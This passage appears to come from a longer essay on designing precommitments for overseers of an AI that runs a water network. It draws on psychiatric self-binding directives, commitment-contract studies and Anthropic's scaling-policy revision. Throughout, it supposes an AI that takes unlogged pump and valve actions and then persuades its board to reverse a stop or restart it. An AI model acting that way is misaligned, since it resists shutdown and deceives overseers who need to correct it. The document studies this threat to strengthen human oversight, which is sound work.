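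In the earlier example of a one-day stop, the board's expected loss was 13.6 if members simply voted on their convictions. If the AI's success rates fall to 64% of their original level after 14 days, in line with the one-month result, they drop from 95% to 61% when stopping is wrong and from 15% to about 10% when it is right. The expected loss then falls to about 9, not counting any loss from the two-week delay.

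That is an improvement, but never restarting the AI would lose only 1. If the two success rates keep falling in proportion, a longer wait brings the loss closer to 1 but never below it. At a loss of 1, the AI's explanation has no influence, so the board would do just as well to ignore it from the start. The proportional decline is an assumption, since the experiments measured average opinions and not the chance that a board would reverse a decision.

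The wait protects the board better if it is used to check the AI's explanation, because a true explanation is more likely than a false one to pass. If a sensor really lost power in March, its memory will still show the outage two weeks later. A member who understood the explanation can still state it without the AI's help, and an engineer who has never spoken to the AI can test it. A sound argument should pass these checks even after the members' excitement about it has faded.

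They do have to remember it, however. On the day of the hearing, the board could write down the AI's main claim in a sentence or two, along with the evidence that would confirm or refute it. This would be safer than rereading the whole conversation before the vote, because an AI persuades partly by making many claims, and members who reread them all might be convinced again.

The time needed for the checks should largely determine how long the board waits. If engineers need four days to recover the sensor's memory and compare it with the repair record, a three-day wait would make the board decide without the results, just as the American buyers have to decide before their goods arrive. A 14-day wait would leave time for the checks and a fresh vote, and some of the influence would also fade. Once the evidence was in, waiting two months for a little more to fade would be hard to justify. If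 the checks are inconclusive, the end of the wait is no reason to restart, because a false explanation can also go undisproved for two weeks.

### Delay the restart, not the stop

A board would make a serious mistake if, to be even-handed, it required 14 days' notice for any change in the AI's status, because stopping the AI is also a change. An AI that had taken unlogged actions would keep control of the pumps for two more weeks and could use that time to explain itself before anyone acted.

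The costs of the two delays can be compared directly. Let *p* again be the probability that stopping is right. Let *ℓ* be the loss from each day the AI runs when it should be off, and *c* the loss from each day it is off when it should be running. Putting off the stop by a day costs *pℓ* on average. Putting off a restart by a day costs at most (1 − *p*)*c*, because the delay does harm only if stopping was wrong. The delay belongs on the restart when

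*pℓ* > (1 − *p*)*c*

If *p* is 90% and a day of running a bad AI is as harmful as a day of needless stoppage, a one-day delay does nine times as much expected harm when it applies to the stop. If running a bad AI is ten times as harmful, the delay does ninety times as much.

Existing cooling-off rules are one-sided in a similar way. A householder can cancel a purchase at once, and a gun buyer can drop out at any time during the wait. In China, one spouse can withdraw a divorce application alone, but both have to return to complete it. Bryan's treaties required a delay before going to war but not before making peace. Each rule delays only the step that lawmakers or diplomats thought people might take too hastily. For the water board, that step would be restarting an AI that has just argued for its own restart.

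But keeping things as they are isn't always the safe choice. Every day of a compulsory wait may be dangerous for someone married to a violent partner, and South Korean courts can shorten or waive the wait in such cases. The board could face a similar problem if manual control were the greater danger. Suppose each day of a needless stop did ten times as much harm as each day of running a bad AI. Even with *p* at 90%, delaying the restart by a day would do slightly more expected harm than delaying the stop by a day, and the board would have little reason to stop the AI automatically.

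### When the board can't wait

A commitment that usually works may still need an exception for emergencies. Manual control might be safe for a fortnight in most conditions but not during a flood or after a chemical spill. But anyone who wants the wait to end has a reason to call the situation urgent. A model consumer law drafted in 1970 would have suspended its three-day right to cancel when a customer asked for goods or services without delay in an emergency. One business in Sovern's survey, which faced no obvious emergency, said it told customers they could give up their right to cancel and have the work start immediately. The AI could similarly try to get the board to cut the wait short by warning that every day without the AI put the public at risk.

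The board can make the exception harder to abuse by tying it to a measurement instead of a judgment. It might allow an early restart only if a meter the AI can't access shows chlorine below a set level and the operators have failed to correct it by hand. Even then, the AI would need control only of the chlorine dosing at the affected plant. The pumps could stay on manual control, and the 14-day wait could continue for everything else.

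## Writing the commitment: lessons from psychiatric directives

The water board's plan so far is an automatic switch to manual control, followed by a 14-day wait before any vote to restart the AI. In January the board must word the plan so that it still holds in June, when the AI and perhaps some of the members will be looking for a way around it. Psychiatrists and patients have long worked on documents meant to survive the signer's own later objections, and their experience shows where the wording tends to fail.

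### Three kinds of document

In a psychiatric advance directive, a person states while well what treatment they want in a future mental health crisis. They can write and sign an ordinary directive alone, whereas the person and the treatment team draw up and sign a joint crisis plan together. A self-binding directive is also a joint document, but Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, note that it authorises involuntary care in advance and that the person cannot revoke it in the circumstances for which they wrote it.

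Precommitment suits bipolar disorder because people with the condition usually lose and then regain decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. Gergel and Owen cite a study in which 97% of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity to decide about treatment. Many regain it in about a month, so they can compare the two states from experience.

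Gergel and Owen describe a man with about twenty admissions who wanted doctors to treat him sooner. During one episode, people took everything from his flat, including the bed. But early in an episode he seems to be in control, so doctors usually judge that he doesn't yet meet the legal threshold for compulsory treatment. By the time he does, much of the damage has happened.

### From warning signs to treatment

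Gergel and Owen propose a procedure that begins while the person is well. A clinician confirms that the person has capacity and that nobody is pressing them to sign. The person lists the behaviour that marked the start of earlier episodes, and can specify how many of these signs must appear before anyone acts. The treatment must be one the clinician recommends based on what happened in those episodes.

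When the signs appear, the team first offers the treatment. If the person refuses, assessors immediately check whether they have lost capacity, using the list as evidence. The team can treat the person by force only if the assessors find that capacity is gone, and a tribunal or court oversees this as it would any compulsory treatment. The document can suggest how long treatment should last and what should end it, but these suggestions don't bind the clinicians. The person can change or revoke the directive at any time while they still have capacity.

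In this model, the signs trigger only an assessment, whereas the Dutch law that Gergel and Owen examined seemed to let them trigger compulsory treatment directly. They describe a directive that allowed doctors to detain and treat a woman for six weeks if she showed two of eight signs, which included unusual spending, inviting people to dinner and buying presents. Healthy people do these things too, and nobody had to check whether she had lost capacity.

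The number of signs makes a large difference. Suppose that each of eight signs turns up by chance in one ordinary fortnight out of ten, independently of the others. The chance of seeing at least two in the same fortnight is

1 − 0.9⁸ − 8 × 0.1 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 19%

A healthy person would then meet the condition about every eleven weeks. If the directive required four signs, the chance would be about 0.5%, or once every seven or eight years. These figures are invented, and real signs tend to occur together. For example, someone planning a party may both invite guests and buy presents. Requiring more signs also delays action, which defeats the purpose for a patient who deteriorates quickly.

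### Dutch and English law

The Netherlands is one of the few countries whose law provides for self-binding directives. It introduced them in 2008, after patients' organisations asked for a way for patients to get compulsory treatment before they became dangerous. The Law on Compulsory Mental Health Care replaced the original rules in January 2020. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) report in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* that few people have completed a directive under either law, and that clinicians rarely give compulsory care on the basis of one.

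One reason is that a court has to authorise the care. A patient can deteriorate within a couple of days, but the procedure usually takes much longer. A nurse practitioner told van Melle and colleagues about a case that everyone, including the court, agreed was urgent, yet the authorisation didn't arrive within the expected three days. The researchers propose that a psychiatrist and someone the patient trusts should apply together, and that a judge should hear the patient and decide within 24 hours.

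England and Wales have no legal provision for self-binding. The *Mental Health Act 2025* (2025) will introduce something weaker, the advance choice document, in which people who have capacity record their decisions, wishes or feelings about psychiatric admission or treatment, for use if they later lose it. Health bodies will have to provide information about these documents and help people write them, but can decide whom it is appropriate to help. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026) notes that this falls short of the statutory right that a parliamentary committee had recommended. Clinicians will have to take the document into account and, according to NHS Providers, give a reason if they decide not to follow it.

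The definition is wide enough for someone to ask for early admission, but clinicians could decline. Under the reformed law, a refusal will carry more weight than a request. Weatherill, Kingston and Eastwood-Jackson (2026) explain in *Spotlight on upcoming Mental Health Act changes* that if a patient has validly refused a medication in advance, clinicians will need both a compelling reason and a second doctor's certificate to give it, except in an emergency.

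These provisions are not yet in force. The act received Royal Assent on 18 December 2025, and Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act 2025* lists only a few sections due to take effect in February 2026, all on other subjects. In April 2026 a health minister told Parliament that public consultation on the accompanying code of practice would take place in early 2027, according to Parallel Parliament's *Mental Health Act 2025* (2026). Weatherill and colleagues don't expect the changes to begin before 2028 or 2029.

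### What patients think, and whether the documents work

In late 2017 the charity Bipolar UK asked the people on its mailing list whether a self-binding statement was a good idea. Gergel and colleagues analysed the answers of 565 people with bipolar disorder who gave their reasons.

| View of self-binding | People | Most common reasons |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 463 (82%) | Illness distorts their thinking (89%) |
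| Ambivalent | 37 (7%) | Practical worries about writing or using the document (97%) |
| Against | 65 (12%) | Practical worries (51%), their thinking when unwell is valid (40%), harms such as loss of rights (40%) |

The survey's response rate was only 5.6%, and people with strong views may have been most likely to answer. The question also began with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. Still, more than a third of those who favoured it knew compulsory detention from experience.

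Academic opinion is more divided. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann et al., 2023) reviewed 50 articles and found that supporters and critics both appeal to autonomy. Supporters think a directive lets people live by their own long-term plans, while critics think it takes away their freedom to refuse treatment at the time. Critics also worry about errors in assessing capacity, practical failures, and whether the earlier self has any right to rule the later one. The paper recommends pilot projects that include help with drafting and an independent review.

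In two interview studies, participants worried about practical problems with psychiatric directives and did not raise the philosophical objection that a person should be free to change their mind. Van Melle's team interviewed seven Dutch patients with directives, 13 professionals and a policy expert. Potthoff's team interviewed 22 patients, relatives, professionals and researchers in Germany, where the law doesn't provide for self-binding, so most answers were hypothetical. Both groups hoped directives would lead to earlier treatment and less harm. But people who already had a directive, or who volunteered to discuss one, were likely to approve of the idea.

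Trials of the milder documents have had mixed results. Graham Thornicroft's large English trial of joint crisis plans, published in 2013, found no significant reduction in compulsory admissions. In 2015, Gergel and Owen judged the evidence for ordinary advance directives "not currently compelling". Stephenson, Scholten and colleagues are more hopeful in *Ulysses looks back* (2026), citing meta-analyses from 2016 and 2019 as evidence that advance planning can reduce compulsory admissions. They also cite Thornicroft's trial as evidence that clinicians often fail to engage with the plans.

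These results provide little evidence about self-binding, because the aims differ. A crisis plan succeeds if it reduces compulsory admissions, whereas someone who writes a self-binding directive may want to be compulsorily admitted earlier. The results are even less informative for the water board, since the trials involved patients and clinicians, and nobody has tested such a document on the overseers of an AI.

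### Patients who keep their capacity

Lundahl and colleagues argue against Ulysses contracts for people with borderline personality disorder, which involves impulses to self-harm and rapid changes of emotion. Some of these patients come to Swedish emergency units and agree to enter hospital only under compulsory care, because they fear they will otherwise give in to suicidal impulses. Swedish mental health law doesn't provide for such arrangements, but most of the psychiatrists in the researchers' earlier studies had come across them.

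Lundahl and colleagues would allow compulsory care only if the patient clearly lacks capacity and will clearly benefit. They think these patients usually don't meet the first condition, because most can still reason and decide about treatment during a crisis. Doctors must presume that a patient has capacity until they can show otherwise, and must judge it separately from the consequences of the patient's choice, so a dangerous choice isn't enough to show that the patient lacks capacity.

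The benefit is also doubtful. Lundahl and colleagues found no evidence that hospital admission prevents suicide in this group, and they warn that taking over a patient's decisions can weaken the patient's ability to cope with the next crisis. Clinicians who detain the patient anyway because it seems safer are assuming that detention does no harm. The researchers grant that nobody knows whether a very short detention, perhaps until the next day, has the same bad effects. They take no position on patients with other diagnoses.

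A board member whom an AI has persuaded is more like these patients than like someone with mania, because the member can still reason and may respond to a good counterargument. By the standard that Lundahl and colleagues apply, incapacity could not justify binding the member. The water board's commitment is easier to defend because it restricts control of a pumping network and leaves members free to go home, speak or resign. But the worry about coping still applies, since members who never have to judge the AI's explanations may get worse at judging them. That is a reason to keep rehearsing with the auditors after the commitment is in place.

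### Jessica

*Ulysses looks back* is, as far as its authors know, the first published account of someone using a self-binding directive in a crisis. Jessica, as they call her, was in her fifties, widowed with two children, and about to start a new job. She had lived with bipolar disorder for decades and had been in hospital four times, once involuntarily. Earlier manic episodes had damaged her career and personal life, and she wanted to be treated early enough next time to keep her new job. She joined a project in south-east London that helped people write crisis documents with a self-binding clause.

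Jessica drafted hers with an independent facilitator, then met the facilitator, her consultant psychiatrist and a relative to complete it. During the meeting, it became clear that she was depressed. She still had the capacity to make decisions about her care, but she found it hard to imagine recovering or to think of different ways a crisis might go. The team postponed the meeting. Her mood worsened and she needed intensive treatment at home before she recovered. At the second meeting she expressed her wishes more fully, and she added a note in her own words that she was less depressed and thinking more clearly.

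The signs of mania she listed were spending lots of money, sleeplessness, inviting random people into her life and having too much energy. If she became "psychotically manic", she needed to be in hospital. She named the drugs she would be most likely to accept and warned staff against olanzapine, which she stops taking when manic because it makes her gain weight. She also refused electroconvulsive therapy. When an interviewer asked what staff should do if she later contradicted the document, she said they should follow the plan she had made when well. The document went into her medical records in August 2021, with an alert that staff must read it. Copies also went to her family doctor, her relatives and a London-wide database.

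When Jessica relapsed, she supported the plan at first, but she rejected it as the mania grew. She said she had been depressed when she made it, so staff should disregard it and respect what she wanted now.

Part of this was true, and the challenge was serious, because a document she had signed without capacity would have had no standing. But staff could check her claim against the document, which contained her note about recovering from depression and the consultant's assessment of her capacity at the time. It also described how she would speak and behave once she had lost capacity, and her current behaviour fitted the description of mania. Stephenson and colleagues report that the clinicians didn't seem to find the conflict especially difficult. Jessica went into hospital under the Mental Health Act.

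Almost a year later, after recovering, she said that staff should follow the wishes she expressed when well and, if necessary, override those she expressed when ill. Her approval came after the event, so it doesn't establish on its own whether staff were right to override her. She kept the self-binding clause but asked for changes to other parts of the directive. The assessment had frightened her, partly because so many people came into her home, and she now wanted staff to call the police only if necessary.

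At least 13 professionals dealt with Jessica on her way to hospital. Only two used the document to plan her treatment, and both came from a team that included people working on the project. Notes from just two clinical meetings mention it, and at one of them Jessica had brought it up herself.

This is a single case, and the researchers chose it partly because it showed self-binding clearly and because Jessica was willing to take part. It shows that a directive can withstand a plausible objection, but not how often one would.

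### Choosing a trigger

Jessica's signs were useful because people who had never met her could recognise most of them. Other signs are harder to judge. One Dutch patient's directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", but the patient struggled to say where normal excitement ended and illness began. When another patient's sister told staff that the patient was getting ill, they replied that they had seen the patient the day before and nothing was wrong. Within a few weeks, it was clear that the sister had been right.

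A vague sign also gives power to whoever interprets it. A professional in the German study feared that a relative might produce the directive during a family quarrel and say it was time to use it. Participants wanted the treating psychiatrist and an independent one to assess the patient's capacity separately. Similarly, two auditors could check the water board's trigger without seeing each other's results.

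A commitment to stop the AI if its conduct "raises serious concerns" would cover more kinds of misconduct than a rule about unlogged actions, but the AI could argue over every word of it. It would also trigger more needless stops, which affects whether the board should bind itself at all. Suppose that at one audit in 50 the AI has done something that justifies a stop, and that when stopping would be wrong, the AI defends itself successfully 95% of the time (*h* = 95%). The table compares two possible triggers, with invented figures for how often each would apply.

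| | Narrow trigger | Broad trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Applies when a stop is justified | 80% | 95% |
| Applies when a stop is not justified | 0.2% | 5% |
| Chance that stopping is right once it applies | 89% | 28% |
| Binding is better if *s* is above (wrongly carrying on is ten times as bad) | 1.2% | 24.5% |
| Binding is better if *s* is above (both mistakes are equally bad) | 11.6% | Never |

In the board's rehearsals, the AI succeeded in 15% of the cases where stopping was right (*s* = 15%). Whichever losses apply, the board should bind itself if the trigger is narrow and listen to the AI if it is broad, because most stops under the broad trigger would be mistakes.

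The narrow trigger misses one justified stop in five. The board can accept this if the commitment includes a plain statement that members may still stop the AI by an ordinary vote for any other reason. Without that statement, the AI could argue that the board had agreed to stop it only for unlogged actions.

### Recording January's state of mind

Jessica's team paused the drafting even though she still had capacity, and this later helped protect the document. A board also has reasons to wait. If the AI spent the previous week discussing log entries with members, or helped write the clause, someone can later say that it influenced the wording. If the network has just had a serious accident, members may be frightened and overestimate the chance that a stop will be right.

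The board should therefore record who had discussed the subject with the AI, what the members had read, which innocent explanations they had considered and what they thought would be lost by stopping needlessly. A later board can then check a claim about January against this record instead of relying on memory, which the AI may by then have influenced.

The most likely challenge is that the members couldn't have known in January what they know in June. This will nearly always be true, just as it was true that Jessica had been depressed during the drafting. The board can answer it in advance by writing that it expected to learn new facts, that it knew some gaps in a log have innocent causes, and that it chose to stop the AI first and examine the facts afterwards. The board can answer other objections from the rehearsals in the same way.

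A board can't foresee every argument, but it can decide in advance how to handle unforeseen ones. The safest rule is that the board may hear such an argument during the stop but can't delay the stop because of it.

### Getting the document to the people who act

Jessica's records included an alert to read the document, but most staff apparently didn't use it. A Dutch psychologist described a similar failure. A patient had asked in her directive for medication as soon as she entered hospital, but her outpatient team didn't tell the ward about the directive until a week later, and she went without medication until then. In both cases, the people treating the patient either didn't know about the document or had no habit of consulting it.

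The operators on duty will carry out the water board's clause, so they need to know it before June. They would learn it better from a practice changeover every few months than from a file marked urgent. They should also have a printed copy, because an AI that manages the company's documents could summarise the clause misleadingly or fail to find it.

A directive can also fail because nobody can carry it out as written. One Dutch psychiatrist worried that if a patient's chosen drug was unavailable, the whole directive would lapse and the team would have to apply for an ordinary court order. The water board should expect similar problems, such as a night with too few operators to run every station by hand, so it should write down which stations to take over first.

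Good drafting takes a modest amount of time. In the project that Jessica joined, each document took an average of 38 minutes with a facilitator and 78 minutes with a clinician.

### No test for a persuaded board member

In Gergel and Owen's proposed model, an assessment of capacity protects patients from a badly chosen trigger. Someone who has only bought a few presents passes the assessment and avoids compulsory treatment. The water board can't copy this step, because no recognised test of capacity detects persuasion by an AI.

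A board member fooled by the AI would easily pass an ordinary assessment. She could explain what the stop involved, weigh its drawbacks and state her decision, perhaps in more detail than before she talked to the AI. People with mania can also reason well, but Gergel and Owen report that they typically lose awareness of their illness and the ability to apply information to themselves. An assessor can look for these changes and compare them with the person's earlier episodes, but a board member has no earlier episodes.

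An assessor also could not infer from a member's decision that the AI had manipulated her. If wanting to restart the AI counted as proof of manipulation, members who had heard a true explanation would fail the test along with those who had heard a false one. Lundahl and colleagues stress that assessors must judge capacity separately from the consequences of the choice, and this test would break that rule. Rehearsals can measure how easily the AI misleads a member in general, but not whether it has misled her this time.

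The trigger therefore has to be an event outside the members' minds, such as a valve that moved without a log entry. In this respect, the water board's commitment resembles the Dutch directive, which requires two signs out of eight, more than the model with an assessment. Since nobody will check whether the members need restraining, the narrow trigger and the evidence test for restarting have to limit the damage from needless stops.

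### The water board's clause

The board could adopt the following text. The numbers are examples, and the board would set its own after testing the meters and timing a practice changeover.

1. An unlogged action is a movement of a pump or valve that the independent meters record and that has no matching entry in the AI's log within five minutes.
2. This clause takes effect when two auditors, working separately, confirm the same three unlogged actions in one audit. The reason for the actions makes no difference.
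3. Within an hour of the auditors' notice, the operators on duty move all pumps and valves to manual control. If they are short of staff, they begin with the largest stations. They do not need a vote of the board, and no member may tell them to wait.
4. Members may hear the AI during the stop. They may vote to restart it after 14 days, but only if engineers have confirmed from the sensors' own memory that a loss of power caused the gaps in the log. The board's emergency rule for chlorine dosing still applies.
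5. All five members voted for this clause on 14 January. None had discussed missing log entries with the AI in the previous 30 days, and the AI took no part in the drafting. In rehearsals, the AI had talked the board out of a justified stop 15% of the time.
6. The members knew that a failed sensor can leave a gap in the log and that a needless stop does harm. They expected to hear new facts and good arguments after the trigger. No fact or argument about the reason for the unlogged actions delays the stop.
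7. The operators keep a printed copy of this clause in the control room and practise the changeover every three months. The auditors attach a copy to their notice.
8. The board may stop the AI for any other reason by an ordinary vote.

Suppose that at ten one morning in June the auditors confirm four unlogged valve movements, and the pumps are on manual control by eleven. At noon the AI explains that a repair crew cut power to a sensor. Three members want to restart the AI at once, because nobody told them in January that repair crews did this. The sixth paragraph already covers that objection, and the engineers have two weeks to read the sensor's memory. But if one of the three had discussed missing log entries with the AI a few days before the January vote, the fifth paragraph would be false, and the members would have a much better argument for setting the whole clause aside.

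## Choosing who enforces the commitment

The water board's clause requires the operators to stop the AI without waiting for a vote and forbids members from delaying them. But the operators work for the board. If three members phone the control room in June and order them to leave the AI running, the operators must either break the clause or defy their employers. The board needs something to hold it to its decision at that moment, which could be its own resolve, money or reputation, an outside person or institution, or the AI itself.

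The earlier example of a one-day stop shows how much depends on this choice. There, a board that always stops expects to lose 1, and a board that follows its convictions after listening expects to lose 13.6. Let *f* be the probability that the enforcer gives way and leaves the board free to do as it likes. The expected loss is

(1 − *f*) × 1 + *f* × 13.6 = 1 + 12.6*f*

An enforcer that gives way one time in ten therefore more than doubles the loss.

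### Whether a decision can bind by itself

Elster thinks a person needs help from outside the will to carry out a decision. Verbeek traces this view to Elster's definition of preference, under which a person prefers one thing to another if and only if they choose it when offered both. On that definition, nobody can act against a present preference. If a commuter will prefer to go into the bar when he reaches it, he will go in, whatever he decided at the office, so he should take a route home that avoids the bar.

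The philosopher Scott Shapiro suggested that a genuine decision is itself such a barrier, because it removes the other option. Verbeek objects that this would make deciding a miracle cure for weakness of will, since anyone who really decided to do the right thing would always do it. If Shapiro were right, we also couldn't blame people for deciding and then failing to follow through.

On Verbeek's own account, a decision gives the commuter a reason to go home but does not force him to. Critics object that people can't create reasons just by deciding. Verbeek answers with the example of a mother who has one treat and two equally deserving children. She decides to toss a coin and give the treat to Jane if it lands tails. Before she decided, tails would have given her no reason to favour Jane, but now, if the coin lands tails, it would be unfair to give the treat to the other child.

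Govert den Hartogh, whom Verbeek discusses, compares an earlier decision to a doctor's orders. A patient follows them because the doctor is better placed to judge, and stops if they learn something that undermines the doctor's judgment. January's board could have this kind of authority over June's, because it decided calmly, before the AI began to argue. Verbeek adds that new information doesn't always justify reopening a decision, because someone who has to act quickly may be so likely to make a mistake that keeping to the plan is wiser.

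The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a related idea, resolute choice. A sophisticated chooser, in the technical sense, predicts what they will want later and picks the best plan they expect to follow. A resolute chooser picks the best plan and carries it out, even if they would choose differently when facing the last step afresh. Suppose the water board would do best to listen to the AI, learn what it can and then stop the AI anyway. A sophisticated board that expects to give in will refuse to listen, while a resolute board can listen and then stop the AI without any outside restraint. Resolute choice is an answer to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls a dynamic choice problem, in which a series of choices serves a person badly although each one looked sensible.

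These accounts explain why it can be rational to keep a resolution, but they don't show that the board will keep it. The AI can argue that the January decision has lost its authority because a failed sensor is the kind of news that would have changed it, and the members would have to judge that argument in June. In rehearsals, the AI talked members out of 15% of justified stops, and the expected loss of 13.6 already includes that failure rate. Verbeek advises people who expect to be unable to act on an earlier decision to take causal measures, such as the commuter's detour.

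### Money

Economists have offered people contracts that lock up their money or fine them for breaking a resolution. For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a rural bank in the Philippines that offered 710 clients a savings account. It paid no extra interest, and clients could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. For *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Giné, Karlan and Zinman had the same bank offer smokers an account whose balance went to charity unless they passed a urine test for nicotine after six months. For *When Commitment Fails* (2018), John tested an account at another Philippine bank. Clients promised regular deposits and chose their own penalty for missing them, which also went to charity.

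| Contract | Accepted the offer | Average effect of the offer | Followed through after signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked savings | 28% | Balances grew by 81 percentage points more than in the control group | 50% made a deposit after the first; 6 of 62 with a target amount reached it within a year |
| Smoking deposit | 11% | 3 percentage points more people passed the test | 34% |
| Regular savings with a penalty | 27% | 429 pesos ($10) more in savings | 45% |

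All three offers helped on average, but most people who signed did not do what they had planned. The evidence for the locked account is weaker than its 81 points suggest, because the difference in average savings between clients offered the account and clients who were only encouraged to save could be due to chance. The smoking result looks more durable, because the offer still raised the pass rate by 3.4 to 5.7 points in a surprise test a year after the start. Of that study's three authors, Karlan was president of stickK.com, a company that sells commitment contracts, and Zinman sat on its research advisory board.

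John's clients who defaulted lost 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of the defaults happened right after the client opened the account, and most of the other clients completed their plans. John takes this as evidence that bad luck was not the main cause, and thinks many clients had set the penalty too low to change their behaviour. In John's 2015 draft of *When Commitment Fails*, 80% of clients chose the smallest penalty the bank allowed. The clients who best understood their own inconsistency were less likely to sign, but chose larger penalties if they did.

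Some people may sign a commitment contract without understanding it. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between a guaranteed $80 and $80 only if they came often enough over the next four weeks. When the condition was at least 12 visits, 49% chose the conditional payment. But 27% to 34% accepted offers that paid only if they came *fewer* times than a set number, and people who accepted one kind of offer tended to accept the other. Carrera and colleagues estimate that the contracts for more exercise left those who accepted them $8 to $19 worse off on average.

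The failures in these experiments matter more to the water board than the average benefits. A saver who gives up halfway still has some savings, but a board that cancels a justified stop gets no benefit from the commitment. If a penalty failed the board as often as it failed John's clients, *f* would be 55% and the expected loss would be 7.9. That rate is only an illustration, because savers fail by missing deposits over several months, whereas the board would fail by voting to cancel on a particular day.

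People who set their own penalties set them too low, and this is the finding most likely to apply to persuasion by an AI. Members who are confident they will resist the AI have little reason to choose a penalty large enough to restrain them once it has convinced them. They might also pay in advance, like someone who buys a year's gym membership to force themselves to exercise. *Ulysses' will* (2012) treats advance payment as a common mistake and suggests a conditional refund instead, so that the person can still lose something by giving up.

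### Which Ulysses the enforcer should trust

An outside enforcer has to answer Pelc's question about how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. *Binding the Self* (2023) proposes that a person's earlier wishes can override their later ones only if the earlier wishes better express values the person still holds. This test works well for someone who values sobriety but is temporarily desperate for a drink.

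It is harder to apply to a board that an AI has persuaded. The members want safe water in both January and June, and have changed their minds only about whether stopping the AI will protect it. To judge which decision better serves that value, an enforcer has to find out whether the sensor failed. If the enforcer does this by listening to the AI, the AI can persuade the enforcer too.

Suppose an enforcer agrees to cancel the stop only if the AI's explanation convinces both the enforcer and the board. If the AI fooled the enforcer as often as it fools the board, and independently, it would undo a justified stop only about 2% of the time, and the expected loss would be 2.1. But an explanation that has fooled five people is probably more likely than usual to fool a sixth. If explanations that fool the board also fool the enforcer half the time, the expected loss rises to 6.9, compared with 1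 if the enforcer ignores all explanations.

The bank in Ashraf and colleagues' experiment used a better method. It allowed early withdrawals for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, but required a hospital bill, a death certificate or papers from a local official. The clerk could check the document without judging how desperate the client sounded. No client used these exceptions in the first six months. The water board's enforcer could similarly check whether engineers had signed a report on the sensor's memory, without discussing what the report meant.

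An enforcer whom nobody can persuade may still have to obey orders. Odysseus's men could ignore their captain while the Sirens sang, but most employees can't count on being able to ignore their employer. A contractor may obey for fear of losing the board's business. The law can also undo the arrangement, because whoever receives a promise can release the person who made it, as Schelling pointed out. If the enforcer owes a duty only to the board, the board can waive it in June. The enforcer should therefore also owe the duty to someone else with an interest in the stop, such as the towns that drink the water.

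### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy that set out the safeguards it would need before its models reached certain dangerous capabilities. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the early policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped the promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did.

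Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the main reason. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic said it could have defined those safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would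 have undermined the policy's purpose.

The new policy still included some conditional promises. Anthropic would delay development if it had a clear lead in highly capable models and couldn't make a strong case that it had contained catastrophic risk. It would also delay if all its leading competitors had strong protections and its own were worse. Beyond that, the company promised regular risk reports, outside review in some circumstances, and safety goals it called "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

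Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in its text that it might change if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had tied itself to the mast. He thought the policy had never needed ironclad promises, because a company will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing its own public standard. He also argued that rigid commitments can force a company into the wrong action when the world changes unexpectedly.

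In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast. This critic argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever its leaders think a pause is a bad idea. Another said that Anthropic had broken a promise that people had based career decisions on. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. A further comment pointed to the money that Anthropic's leaders stood to make. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless.

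Nobody outside Anthropic could hold it to the pause. Under version 3.0 of the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic has to publish a change by the day it takes effect but doesn't need an outsider's consent. Its list of versions shows three more revisions by 26 May 2026.

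Reputation had some effect. Anthropic says the earlier policy pushed it to build better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. Karnofsky believes the company would not otherwise have made its models so hard to misuse for this purpose. But he saw no plausible way to meet the next set of requirements in time without pausing, potentially for years, or accepting restrictions with a similar effect. Embarrassment, like a fine, secures compliance only while complying is easier to bear than the penalty. An outside enforcer could have held Anthropic to its promise, which would have been harmful if the company's reasons for abandoning it were sound and beneficial if they weren't.

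Anthropic did not cite persuasion by an AI among its reasons, so the case doesn't show how well a board would resist such persuasion. But the water board's clause has the same weakness, because the members who adopted it in January could repeal it in June.

### The AI as its own enforcer

The board could give the job to the AI instead. In January, it would tell the AI to hand over control of the pumps when the auditors confirmed the trigger, and to refuse to take it back for 14 days, whatever the members said. This would cost almost nothing, because the AI is always running and already connected to every pump.

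The AI is a poor choice to enforce a board's commitment not to give it more control. The commitment matters most when the AI has done something wrong and has talked the board into overlooking it. An AI willing to do that is unlikely to turn down the control it has just argued for. If only a well-behaved AI would enforce the commitment, enforcement would fail in exactly the cases the board wrote it for.

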